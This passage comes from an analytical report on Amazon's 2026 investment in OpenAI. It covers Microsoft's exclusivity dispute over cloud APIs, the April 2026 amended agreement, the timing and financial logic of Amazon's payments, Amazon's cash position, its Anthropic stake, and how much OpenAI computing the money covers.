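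Within about a week of gaining this freedom, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract to rent computing from AWS and said it would start immediately, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI, Amazon strike $38 billion deal for ChatGPT maker to use AWS*. AWS was already supplying OpenAI with computing power months before Amazon agreed to invest. 张's summary obscures this by describing the April 2026 agreement as the moment when AWS could formally begin to do so. Microsoft could no longer stop AWS from renting chips to OpenAI, but it could still object if AWS sold OpenAI's models to other customers.

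Two of Microsoft's remaining rights stood in the way of such sales. One was an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, which Microsoft used in products such as its Copilot assistant. The other made Microsoft's Azure the only cloud that could offer OpenAI's "stateless" application programming interfaces (APIs), through which a customer's software sends requests to a model.

### Stateless and stateful services

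A stateless service keeps no record of earlier requests, so when a user asks a follow-up question, the developer's software has to send the earlier conversation to the model again. A stateful service stores the conversation for the developer.

This matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Suppose an airline uses an agent to rebook stranded passengers. The agent reads a passenger's message, searches for flights, picks one and waits for an employee to approve the cost. With a stateless API, the airline's own software must store the messages, the flight list and the agent's permissions, and send the relevant parts to the model at every step. The cloud provider does that work if the service is stateful, and the agent can resume when the approval arrives three hours later.

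In February 2026, Amazon and OpenAI announced that they were building a stateful service for agents. It would run on Bedrock, AWS's platform for using AI models. AWS also became the only outside cloud provider that could sell Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies to build and manage teams of agents.

Microsoft's exclusive right covered stateless APIs, so a stateful service arguably fell outside it. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* makes this argument and describes the distinction as partly a legal device. The article discloses that DeepLearning.AI founder Andrew Ng sits on Amazon's board.

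The distinction is hard to maintain in practice because a stateful service still has to use a model, and the model retains nothing between requests. In the airline example, the service sends the model a new prompt at each step, just as the airline's own software would have done, and some cloud has to run that model. Under the February plan, Azure would host any stateless requests that arose from the Amazon collaboration, so an agent running on AWS would apparently have sent its prompts to a model in a competitor's data centre.

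Accounts differ on where Frontier would run. GeekWire wrote that it would stay on Azure and AWS would only distribute it. According to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, customers who bought Frontier through Amazon would get it from Bedrock, and only OpenAI's direct customers would get it from Azure. If Bedrock ran the models as well as the software around them, Amazon would have been selling OpenAI's technology without Azure, and Microsoft believed its contract ruled that out.

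### Microsoft's threat to sue

At first Microsoft gave no public sign of a dispute. On February 27, the day of Amazon's deal, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their agreements had always allowed for collaborations like the one with Amazon, and that Azure would continue to host Frontier.

On March 18, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against both OpenAI and Amazon. According to Tanna's summary, Microsoft executives thought the plan for Frontier was unworkable and would violate the spirit of their contract, if not the letter. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told the newspaper, "We will sue them if ..."

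Those two remarks suggest that Microsoft was less sure of its case than the threat implied. Courts mostly enforce the wording of a contract, and the executives seem to have accepted that the plan might comply with it. The threat was also conditional. OpenAI had not yet launched Frontier on AWS, and the companies were trying to settle the matter before it did.

Reuters could not verify the report at first, but a Microsoft spokesperson then sent it a statement. Slashdot's *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (2026) quotes the statement from a later version of the story. The spokesperson called Azure's exclusive position in stateless APIs a "legal obligation" and expressed confidence that OpenAI would honour it. This confirms that Microsoft was defending that exclusivity, though the spokesperson did not mention a lawsuit.

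Microsoft objected to the way AWS would distribute Frontier. Amazon was buying its $50 billion of OpenAI shares under separate contracts, as BTW Media's *Microsoft weighs legal challenge over Amazon OpenAI cloud deal* points out, but headlines about a "$50 billion cloud deal" made the dispute look like a challenge to that investment. If Microsoft had won in court, Amazon could probably still have bought the shares, but it would have had less reason to want them.

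BTW Media found no public record of a lawsuit. *How Nadella and Altman Averted a Legal War Over AWS*, by Holmes and Muppidi of The Information, credits the chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI with avoiding one. Microsoft had good reasons to settle. It owned a large part of OpenAI, which stood to lose up to $35 billion if its collaboration with Amazon collapsed. Microsoft also received a share of OpenAI's revenue from partnerships with other cloud providers, so it would earn some money from sales on AWS.

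### The agreement of April 27

OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published the same statement about their new terms on Monday, April 27. OpenAI could now offer all its products on any cloud. The agreement removed both rights that had stood in Amazon's way.

| | After October 2025 | After April 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where customers could use OpenAI's models | Stateless APIs on Azure only | Any cloud, but new products normally ship first on Azure |
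| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue | The same percentage through 2030, up to an undisclosed total |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resold | None |
| Effect of OpenAI reaching AGI | Would have changed the companies' relationship | No effect on OpenAI's payments |

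Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner" and a major shareholder. It also gets new products first on Azure, unless it "cannot and chooses not to" support the capabilities they need. Read literally, that exception applies only when Microsoft is both unable and unwilling. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, takes it to apply when Microsoft is either one, which seems more sensible. The statement does not specify how long Azure's head start lasts, so even a day might meet the requirement.

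Commentators disagree about what persuaded Microsoft to give up its exclusive rights. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes a financial exchange in which Microsoft no longer has to share revenue from the OpenAI products it resells. Siegler, in *Microsoft Claws Away 'The Clause' as OpenAI Claws Back Some Independence*, thinks OpenAI gave up the AGI clause in return. That clause could have ended Microsoft's exclusive position once OpenAI reached AGI, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

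Both accounts are consistent with the published terms. Microsoft gave up an exclusive position that it might have lost anyway, and in return got payments that no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress. OpenAI got a limit on those payments and access to the customers of every other cloud provider.

### OpenAI's models on AWS

Amazon began selling OpenAI's models the next day. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had written on Monday that they would reach Bedrock "in the coming weeks", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's new Microsoft deal opens door to Amazon* (2026). On Tuesday, April 28, AWS head Matt Garman said in San Francisco that GPT-5.4 was already available on Bedrock in preview. GPT-5.5 and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, were to follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026).

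In an interview quoted in Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026), Garman said that AWS customers had wanted this "for a really long time". For three years, companies that wanted OpenAI's newest models had taken their business to Microsoft.

Under the February terms, ordinary API access to OpenAI's models stayed exclusive to Azure, and Amazon had planned around that restriction by building a stateful service. The April agreement ended that exclusivity, as GeekWire's *Microsoft and OpenAI revamp partnership with trial in Elon Musk suit* explains, so AWS could sell API access as well as Frontier. Amazon no longer needed the distinction between stateless and stateful services to justify what it sold.

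Siegler argues that the whole amendment was meant to get OpenAI's models onto AWS, and that the companies wanted to finish it before Tuesday's event. The quick launch supports that view, since Amazon could hardly have prepared it overnight. Jury selection in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft also began on April 27, so the defendants may have had a second reason to settle their differences by then.

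### Whether the dates fit

If the explanation is right, Amazon should have made its first payment under the commitment letter after April 27. It almost certainly did, because Amazon mentioned no such payment in its April 30 report and described the whole $35 billion as a commitment still to be met.

The omission is not proof, because Amazon's note on OpenAI also omits the sales deal announced on April 28. But a company can more easily leave out a product launch than a $13.7 billion payment in a note on its investments.

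The notice period is also consistent with this view. If Amazon had sent notice of an elective purchase on April 27, it would normally have paid on Tuesday, May 5, well within the second quarter but too late for the April 30 report.

Amazon was obliged to invest the first $15 billion, and it paid within two weeks of the reported threat to sue, while Microsoft and OpenAI were still in dispute. It had a choice about the remaining shares, however, and bought none until Microsoft had given up its exclusive rights. Amazon was not short of money, since it bought $5 billion of Anthropic shares in April.

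This pattern is consistent with the dispute holding Amazon back, but the evidence is modest. Amazon had until the end of 2028 to buy the shares, so two months without a purchase hardly need explaining. There is no sign that it had planned to buy any in March or April.

This view explains the July payment less well. If Microsoft's previous contract had been the only obstacle, Amazon could have bought all the shares in early May, but it did not finish until July.

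The timing of Amazon's purchases suggests that the April agreement was not the secret milestone that obliged it to pay. If it had been, the sources' account and a mandatory payment would both be right. But Amazon did not buy all the remaining shares by May 6, as it would normally have had to do in that case, or by May 7, the deadline if the milestone was the launch of GPT-5.4 on Bedrock.

### Why Amazon did not keep waiting

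Amazon did not formally need Microsoft's agreement to invest. The readable text of the commitment letter mentions Microsoft only in a definition that excludes investors from OpenAI's affiliates. The April agreement therefore matters mainly because it reduced a commercial risk.

If Amazon had bought all the shares in March and Microsoft had then persuaded a court to keep Frontier off AWS, Amazon would have held $50 billion of OpenAI shares without an important part of the collaboration it had negotiated alongside them. By holding back $35 billion, Amazon limited that risk.

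After April 27 this protection was worth much less, because Microsoft had agreed to the sales it had threatened to fight. Amazon therefore gave up less by paying in May than it would have in March, which helps explain why it surrendered its leverage over OpenAI.

Even with a cheaper payment, Amazon had reasons to hold on to its money. The price was fixed, so Amazon could have paid the same for the shares in 2027 or 2028 even if OpenAI had become far more valuable. In the meantime, $35 billion invested at 4% would have earned $1.4 billion a year.

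Amazon also apparently did not have to pay the $35 billion before it could sell OpenAI's models. GPT-5.4 was on Bedrock on April 28, and Amazon's report two days later showed no purchase under the commitment letter.

Amazon and OpenAI may have privately agreed in April that Amazon would invest the rest soon and OpenAI would press Microsoft for broader rights than the February deal required. Then it would be literally true that Amazon "finally" agreed to the full amount, as the sources said, even though it had already committed to that amount in February. But no one has reported such an agreement, and Amazon repeated the February terms in its April 30 report without mentioning one, though it did disclose there that it had amended its commercial contract with Anthropic since the end of March.

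## The view that Amazon gained by paying sooner

Amazon may have paid early because it saw an advantage in owning the shares sooner. By the end of July, it had bought all of them at the February price, and a later breakdown in its relations with OpenAI could no longer stop it from getting them. The payment also gave OpenAI, a large AWS customer, more cash to spend.

No Amazon executive is known to have argued that Amazon gained by paying sooner. The closest is Andy Jassy's explanation of why Amazon was investing at all. In a LinkedIn post quoted by GeekWire, he predicted that OpenAI would be one of the big winners in AI, said that Amazon could help it grow, and expected "a strong return for Amazon over the long term". These are reasons to own the shares, but they would have applied equally in 2027, and the rest of the case for paying early is inference.

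### The price and the size of the stake

At $687.69 a share, Amazon's $50 billion bought about 72.7 million shares.

The letter fixed this price until the end of 2028, so Amazon did not have to hurry to get it. The price was also not an obvious bargain by July. OpenAI's reported valuation at the start of August, $852 billion, appears to come from the same funding round, so Amazon was paying roughly the latest known price. The fixed price would become valuable only if OpenAI's shares rose later.

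The reported size of the stake is harder to explain. The Financial Times put it at about 5%, according to 张's summary. But at $687.69 each, Amazon's 72.7 million shares are worth about $50 billion, which is 5.9% of the $852 billion valuation. A 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion, $7.4 billion less than Amazon paid.

Amazon declined to comment on its percentage, and the summary does not explain the gap. Rounding alone does not explain it either, since 5.9% would normally round to 6%. The newspaper may have used a larger share count. Ownership percentages often include shares that a company has promised to employees or other investors but not yet issued, and a headline valuation may leave some of these out.

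If Amazon owns exactly 5%, OpenAI would have about 1.45 billion shares, about 215 million more than the valuation implies. OpenAI is unlikely to have sold that many new shares since the round announced in February, because at the price Amazon paid they would have brought in about $148 billion, more than the whole round. If "about 5%" means 5.4%, the difference shrinks to about 107 million shares, which promised shares could more easily explain. The most likely explanation is a larger share count combined with loose rounding, but only OpenAI's share register or its eventual listing documents could confirm it.

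Paying sooner probably also gave Amazon more votes. The commitment letter mentions a class called "Series C-NV", presumably nonvoting, which suggests that ordinary Series C shares carry votes. But a stake of 5% or 6% gives little control, particularly in a company where Microsoft received 27% in 2025.

### What Amazon could have lost by waiting

The final date of December 31, 2028, created little risk that Amazon would lose the shares. Amazon could have bought them at any time before a listing with about a week's notice, so it would have missed the deadline only if it decided not to buy or overlooked the date.

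The collaboration agreement was a more serious risk, because a valid termination would have ended both OpenAI's duty to sell the remaining shares and Amazon's duty to buy them. This link gave Amazon leverage while OpenAI needed the money, but it could have worked against Amazon if OpenAI's value rose. If the shares had doubled in value by 2028, Amazon would have been entitled to buy $70 billion of shares for $35 billion, and OpenAI would have had a reason to end the collaboration first to avoid selling at that discount.

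Paying in full removed that temptation. This is probably the best financial argument for paying early, but it depends on a contract that neither company has published. If OpenAI could terminate only after a serious breach by Amazon, the risk was small and mostly under Amazon's control.

Amazon could also have waited for signs of trouble and then bought the shares. OpenAI could have delayed the closing for regulatory reasons, so a termination might have taken effect before the purchase closed. But Amazon would have had to misjudge the timing of the dispute by several weeks to lose its shares this way.

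Regulators were another possible obstacle. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026), an item on Amazon's second-quarter filing, observes that nonvoting stock has historically kept such investments outside formal merger review. If Amazon's OpenAI shares carry votes, they lack that protection, and a long wait would have given regulators more time to object, though none is known to have done so.

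Paying early also made Amazon's cash planning easier, though this was a smaller benefit. Until it paid, Amazon had to keep up to $35 billion readily available, because OpenAI could reach its secret milestone and trigger the payment in any week.

### Paying in July compared with waiting

In exchange for these benefits, Amazon gave up interest of about $1.4 billion a year at 4%. OpenAI's listing process is due to begin in 2027, according to 环球网, and the total depends on the month in which the payment would have fallen due. Amazon would have earned about $0.6 billion by waiting if the payment had fallen due in January 2027, five months after July, and about $2 billion if it had fallen due in December 2027.

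Waiting could have earned Amazon more than interest, depending on what happens to OpenAI. The table below assumes, for simplicity, that Amazon paid the whole $35 billion at the end of July 2026. The price changes are invented to show how the contract works and are not forecasts.

| What happens | Value of the $35 billion of shares | Result of paying in July 2026 | Result of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
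| OpenAI lists in July 2027 at a price 50% higher | $52.5 billion | Gain of $17.5 billion | Gain of $17.5 billion, plus $1.4 billion of interest |
| OpenAI lists in July 2027 at a price 40% lower | $21 billion | Loss of $14 billion | Loss of $14 billion, less $1.4 billion of interest |
| Nothing obliges Amazon to pay by the end of 2028, and the shares are up 50% | $52.5 billion | Gain of $17.5 billion | Amazon buys by choice and gains $17.5 billion, plus about $3.4 billion of interest |
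| Nothing obliges Amazon to pay by the end of 2028, and the shares are down 40% | $21 billion | Loss of $14 billion | Amazon does not buy, loses nothing and earns about $3.4 billion of interest |

If OpenAI lists, the listing price doesn't affect the comparison between paying early and waiting. Amazon would have had to buy the shares at $687.69 whether the market valued them at $1,032 or $413, so it could gain only the interest by waiting.

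The low-price case is somewhat worse for early payment than the table shows. A company that lists at a 40% discount may be in serious trouble, and the closing conditions might then have let Amazon avoid the purchase and the loss. By paying in July, Amazon took on the full risk of anything going wrong before a listing, though as a preferred shareholder it would probably get some money back before the common shareholders did.

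If nothing ever triggers payment, Amazon gives up much more by paying early. It could have watched OpenAI for another 29 months and bought the shares only if they were worth more than they cost. In the table's last row, that option and the interest are together worth $17.4 billion.

Waiting is therefore better for Amazon in every row, as long as it would not have lost its right to buy the shares. If Amazon expected the shares to rise 50% within a year, that right was worth $17.5 billion, and an 8% chance of losing it would have cancelled out $1.4 billion of interest. If Amazon expected the shares to double, a 4% chance would have been enough.

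Those thresholds are not high, and an optimist about OpenAI could reasonably have paid early to remove the risk. But if the shares had fallen, the end of the collaboration agreement would have released Amazon from a bad purchase. The argument therefore works only if Amazon was fairly sure the shares would rise. Jassy seems to have been, since he described OpenAI as a future winner.

Early payment did not protect Amazon any better against dilution. Series C shares convert into common stock at a set "conversion price". Investors in private companies often negotiate a clause that lowers this price if the company later sells shares at a lower price, so each preferred share converts into more common shares. If the conversion price fell from $687.69 to $600, the 50.9 million shares in the letter would become about 58.3 million common shares. Amazon did not publish the adjustment formula with the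 letter, so this is only an illustration.

Under the letter, shares Amazon had not yet bought were to receive the same adjustments as shares OpenAI had already issued, so Amazon could not improve its protection by buying in July. Without that clause, it would have had good reason to buy before OpenAI raised money at a lower price.

Buying early might have let Amazon sell its shares sooner after a listing, but probably not by much. Securities law will still limit its sales after the expected lock-up, according to 钛媒体. American rules generally require buyers of unregistered shares to wait at least six months after paying before selling them freely to the public. If Amazon had bought a few weeks before a listing, that period would have ended at about the same time as a typical six-month lock-up.

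### Amazon's cash position

Amazon could afford the $35 billion, but it had less spare cash than its profits suggest. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus what it spends on property and equipment. Amazon's free cash flow had fallen 95% to $1.2 billion for the 12 months to March, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years* (2026), and it then turned negative.

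| 12 months to | Cash from operations | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| June 30, 2026 | $161.4 billion | −$7.6 billion |
| September 30, 2026 | $168.3 billion | −$42.4 billion |

The June figures come from Amazon (2026) and the September ones from its third-quarter results. Amazon's operations brought in more money than a year before, but its spending on data centres and chips grew faster. Free cash flow excludes share purchases, so the OpenAI payments did not cause the shortfall and were an additional use of cash.

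Amazon also raised its forecast of 2026 capital spending to about $220 billion on July 30, days after the final notice to buy or pay would probably have gone out. Analysts had expected $206.1 billion (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026, *Amazon postQ*). Amazon had bought $98.4 billion of property and equipment in the first half of the year, which left more than $120 billion for the second half.

To cover all this, Amazon raised $67 billion of long-term debt in the first half of 2026, $53.4 billion of it between January and March. Thrift (2026), who writes for an accounting software blog, calculated in *Amazon Q2 2026 Earnings* that Amazon's long-term debt nearly doubled in six months, from $65.6 billion to $128.9 billion. Thrift puts Amazon's cash and cash equivalents at $78.2 billion on June 30, down from the $101.8 billion Amazon reported for March 31.

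Amazon also owned about $41 billion of marketable securities in March and bought slightly more than it sold in the second quarter. It probably entered July with around $121 billion that it could access quickly. The $21.3 billion payment would have used about 18% of that, which is a lot for a voluntary purchase but not enough to put Amazon in difficulty.

Because Amazon was borrowing, 4% may understate the cost of paying early. After paying OpenAI, Amazon would have to borrow more to spend the same amount on data centres. If new debt cost Amazon 5%, paying the $35 billion early cost it $1.75 billion a year.

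July may nevertheless have been a convenient time to pay. If Amazon was going to buy the shares eventually, it may have preferred to do so while it still had cash from the spring's borrowing, before the heaviest capital spending. Its finances did tighten afterwards, as the September figure shows. Investors were also more optimistic in July. Amazon's shares rose more than 9% in after-hours trading on July 30 (Gerut, 2026, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*). On October 29, they initially fell 5% after hours, as investors worried about AI spending and weaker advertising sales (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*).

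Cash planning may also explain why Amazon split the $35 billion. It bought $13.7 billion of OpenAI shares and $10 billion of Anthropic shares in the second quarter, a total of $23.7 billion. Its cash balance, including restricted cash, fell by $23.8 billion that quarter. If it had also bought the remaining OpenAI shares by June 30, the balance would have fallen by about $45 billion, unless Amazon had borrowed more or sold securities. By leaving $21.3 billion for July, it spent similar amounts on the two AI companies in consecutive quarters. The amounts are consistent with this explanation, but no one at Amazon has said that it planned the payments this way.

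### More money for a customer

Unlike an ordinary shareholder, Amazon also sells to OpenAI, which gave it another reason to want OpenAI to have enough cash. OpenAI has promised to buy computing from AWS for years, and analysts at William Blair estimated that OpenAI's business could bring AWS roughly $17 billion a year, according to GeekWire. OpenAI is also one of the two leading AI companies that Amazon names as large customers for its Trainium chips. If OpenAI ran short of cash, AWS could lose revenue and Amazon could lose one of the customers that best help it promote Trainium.

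AWS kept 39.4% of its revenue as operating profit in the second quarter. At that margin, $17 billion of annual sales would produce about $6.7 billion of operating profit. By this rough calculation, paying early was worth the $1.4 billion of lost interest if OpenAI would otherwise have cut its AWS spending by at least about a fifth. The cut would have to be larger if OpenAI gets large discounts, as a customer of its size probably does.

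One problem with this argument is that AWS was short of capacity, not customers. According to Gerut, Jassy said on July 30 that even with $220 billion of spending, Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand. If OpenAI had rented less, AWS could presumably have rented most of that capacity to someone else. OpenAI's endorsement of Trainium would have been harder to replace, but it does not obviously depend on Amazon paying in July.

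The other problem is that there is no public sign that OpenAI would have missed a payment to AWS that summer without another $21.3 billion. It was still losing money, but it had recently raised tens of billions of dollars from other investors and had received $28.7 billion from Amazon by the end of June. Amazon was free to buy shares at any time, so it could have waited until OpenAI needed the money.

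Amazon may instead have received something in return for paying early. Its third-quarter results list OpenAI among the companies that signed new AWS agreements after the end of July. Amazon also released a public preview of a service, partly powered by OpenAI, for building AI agents, and added several of OpenAI's newest models to Bedrock. If OpenAI offered better commercial terms in exchange for early payment, the benefit could easily have exceeded the interest.

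No source reports that Amazon combined its investment with commercial negotiations in July, though doing so would have fit its past practice. It did so with OpenAI in February and apparently with Anthropic in the spring. OpenAI appears in the third-quarter list alongside more than 20 other organisations, with no indication that its agreement was related to the investment.

### The parallel investment in Anthropic

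Amazon was buying shares in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, at the same time. It has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic and had paid $18 billion of that by the end of July, according to 张. Herrera reports that Anthropic's prospectus, published in October, gives about the same figures, with around $18 billion invested and up to $15 billion more to come.

The total consists of the $8 billion Amazon had invested by the end of 2025, the $5 billion of shares it bought in April 2026 and the $20 billion it agreed to make available in stages. Amazon could also invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's later funding rounds, and any such purchase would reduce the $20 billion. Amazon bought $10 billion of Anthropic shares in the second quarter, so it probably used that $5 billion option almost at once, which would leave the $15 billion stated in the prospectus.

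钛媒体's *亚马逊：第二季度向OpenAI的C轮优先股投资137亿美元，上半年累计287亿美元* lists another $1.3 billion of Anthropic convertible notes for the same quarter. That would bring the amount paid to $19.3 billion, which does not match the other two sources. It is also hard to reconcile with Amazon's cash flow statement, where the net outflow under the heading that covers such investments was $24.4 billion, only $0.7 billion more than the known OpenAI and Anthropic share purchases. The notes may belong to the second quarter of 2025, which the filing would have shown for comparison.

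Anthropic has been an extraordinarily good investment so far. At the end of March, Amazon valued its Anthropic shares and notes at $74.2 billion, after investing $8 billion. In the second quarter it recorded another $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mostly from Anthropic. (Malik's February estimate that Amazon owned roughly 7.8% looks too low beside these accounts, since $74.2 billion is almost a fifth of the $380 billion valuation that Malik gives for Anthropic.)

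That experience could have made Amazon keener to own OpenAI shares, but it is a weaker argument for buying them early. Amazon's option to join Anthropic's later funding rounds apparently had no fixed price, so Amazon could expect to pay more if it waited while Anthropic's value rose. The price of the OpenAI shares was already fixed, so Amazon could have had the same gain by paying later.

Amazon's eagerness to use its Anthropic option suggests that it generally prefers to buy shares in leading AI companies as soon as it can. It spent about $60 billion on Anthropic and OpenAI in the first seven months of 2026, including the first $15 billion for OpenAI. According to 张, both investments follow the same strategy, in which Amazon wants the two companies to use Trainium and AWS customers to have access to both sets of models. A company with that strategy might not think of the $35 billion mainly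 as a financial option to hold for as long as possible.

### The recorded value of the OpenAI shares

Under the accounting method described in its first-quarter report, Amazon changes the recorded value of its OpenAI shares only when it can observe a new price, such as one from a later funding round, or when the investment has lost value. It reports the resulting gains and losses in non-operating income.

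At the end of March, Amazon still carried its first $15 billion investment in OpenAI at about cost. Amazon reported $48.1 billion for the group of private investments that includes its OpenAI shares. Anthropic preferred stock made up $32 billion of that, leaving $16.1 billion for OpenAI and every smaller holding.

Paying early does not seem to have given Amazon an accounting advantage. Amazon accounted for the unpaid commitment the same way as the shares it already owned, so it may have been able to record a gain on the commitment without paying first. It also included future funding commitments in its maximum possible loss. That loss was therefore about $50 billion in Amazon's accounts both before and after it paid, even though it might never have had to invest the last $35 billion.

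No later change in the shares' value has become public. Amazon attributed its second-quarter gain primarily to Anthropic. In the third quarter, the first in which it held all its OpenAI shares, it earned $28.1 billion from operations and $20.7 billion after tax. Ordinary taxes would account for most of the difference, so a large gain on OpenAI is unlikely unless a loss elsewhere offset it. Amazon attributed the fall in its profit from a year earlier to a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic in 2025 that was not repeated. The OpenAI shares are therefore probably still on its books at close to the $50 billion it paid.

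## How much computing the money pays for

Amazon's $35 billion would pay for a little over eight months of computing at the rate OpenAI expected to spend in 2026. It equals nearly two years of OpenAI's payments to AWS, but two and a half months of the average computing bill OpenAI expects through 2030. Most of the money probably went towards computing OpenAI had already agreed to buy.

### What OpenAI rents

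OpenAI rents most of its computing. A cloud provider such as AWS supplies chips installed in servers, along with the network that connects them, the building, the cooling and the electricity. OpenAI uses some of this capacity to train new models and the rest to answer users' requests. Chips that train a model together exchange results constantly, so they usually sit close to one another. Users' requests are mostly independent, so OpenAI can spread them over many data centres.

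Companies often state the size of these contracts in gigawatts, based on how much electricity the equipment can draw at any moment. A gigawatt is a billion watts, which GeekWire compares to the output of a large nuclear power plant. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, one gigawatt can run 500,000 chips.

Gigawatts are a rough measure of computing, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. The research group Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, 2.5 to 3 times as much as a year earlier, but it expects the amount of computing they can do to grow about fourfold. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" range.

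### The AWS contract

OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS in November 2025 that gave it access to hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's AI chips, with an option to add tens of millions of ordinary processors, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Amazon strike 7-year, $38 billion deal*. Ordinary processors run the conventional software around a model, such as the tools an AI agent uses.

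On the day of Amazon's investment in February 2026, the companies expanded the contract by $100 billion over eight years. The expansion includes the 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, which covers two generations of the chip. Amazon expected to start delivering the newer one, Trainium4, in 2027.

Spread evenly, the original contract costs OpenAI $5.4 billion a year and the expansion $12.5 billion, or $17.9 billion in total. At that rate, $35 billion covers just over 23 months. 鲍 and 张, in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足*, describe the two parts as a single eight-year, $138 billion contract. That comes to $17.3 billion a year, so the $35 billion would cover 24 months. William Blair's estimate of roughly $17 billion a year is close to both annual figures.

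The companies have not disclosed the payment schedule. Payments probably start low and rise, because AWS has to install the chips before OpenAI can use them and Trainium4 was not due until 2027. If payments for the expansion grew by the same amount every year, they might rise from $2.8 billion in the first year to $22.2 billion in the eighth. With the original contract added, OpenAI would pay AWS $8.2 billion in the first year, $11 billion in the second and $13.8 billion in the third. On this hypothetical schedule, $35 billion would cover a little more than three years.

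If the expansion's whole $100 billion pays for Trainium, OpenAI is paying roughly $50 billion per gigawatt over eight years. In late 2025, its commitments to all suppliers totaled about $1.4 trillion for roughly 30 gigawatts, according to Fortune (2025), or about $47 billion per gigawatt. At the Trainium price, $35 billion pays for 0.7 gigawatts over the life of a contract. OpenAI is likely to have about eight times that much running by the end of 2026.

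### OpenAI's revenue and costs

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Adjusted operating costs fell from $2.50 to about $2.09 per dollar of revenue. Including employees' pay in shares, which does not use cash, the third-quarter operating loss was about $13.5 billion.

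On December 1, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that OpenAI's spending had accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. Cash burn is the cash a company spends minus the cash it takes in, not counting money raised from investors or lenders. The $45 billion is about 80% above OpenAI's earlier forecast, so that forecast must have been around $25 billion.

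OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 on revenue of $35 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). It would therefore pay out roughly $80 billion that year, if customers pay at about the time OpenAI records the sales. OpenAI expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, even if revenue triples to about $105 billion (Dina, 2026).

Computing accounts for most of that. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in May that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026 (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says*). Epoch AI puts this at triple the 2025 computing amount. OpenAI spent $34 billion in total in 2025, against $13 billion of revenue (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Brockman's figure may now be too low, because he gave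 it before spending sped up.

OpenAI has also changed its long-term target several times. It set the goal of $600 billion through 2030 in February, according to Reuters' *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (2026). The projection later rose to $750 billion, according to Hess's *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (2026). News of the increase came out on July 22, about a week before Amazon's last payment reportedly arrived. The $150 billion increase is more than four times the $35 billion from Amazon.

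In a July presentation for a computing deal, OpenAI gave a still higher figure, $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cautions that this figure covers "infrastructure" as well as computing, so part of the increase may come from a wider definition. In the same presentation, OpenAI projected that it would burn $278 billion over the five years, down from the $305 billion it projected in May. It expects higher revenue to pay for much of the computing, and its partners are financing a large part of the construction.

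OpenAI has spread its commitments across several suppliers, and the published terms are hard to compare because some are in dollars and others in gigawatts.

| Supplier or site | What OpenAI has agreed to | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | An additional $250 billion of Azure services | Not disclosed |
| AWS | $138 billion, including 2 gigawatts of Trainium | $38 billion over seven years, $100 billion over eight |
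| Oracle | 6 gigawatts of data centre capacity | Mostly still in development |
| Pike County, Ohio | Up to about 8 gigawatts | First 0.8 gigawatts by 2028 |

The Microsoft and AWS commitments add up to $388 billion, 11 times what Amazon paid in the second quarter and July. OpenAI is also developing its own chip, Jalapeno, with the chipmaker Broadcom, which plans to deploy 1.3 gigawatts of the chips in Broadcom's 2027 financial year. Those chips may go into data centres that other contracts already cover, so adding the 1.3 gigawatts to the capacity in those contracts could count some of it twice.

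### How long $35 billion lasts

How much computing the $35 billion pays for depends mainly on whether it has to cover the whole computing bill or only the part of OpenAI's spending that its customers do not pay for.

| Measure | Amount per year | How long $35 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|
| AWS contract, spread evenly | $17.9 billion | 23 months |
| Cash burn in 2026, earlier forecast | about $25 billion | 17 months |
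| Cash burn in 2027, forecast | $40 billion | 10.5 months |
| Cash burn in 2026, latest forecast | $45 billion | 9.3 months |
| Computing in 2026 | $50 billion | 8.4 months |
| Average cash burn, 2026–2030 | $55.6 billion | 7.6 months |
| Average computing, 2026–2030, from the $750 billion projection | $150 billion | 2.8 months |
| Average computing and infrastructure, 2026–2030, from the $856 billion projection | $171 billion | 2.5 months |

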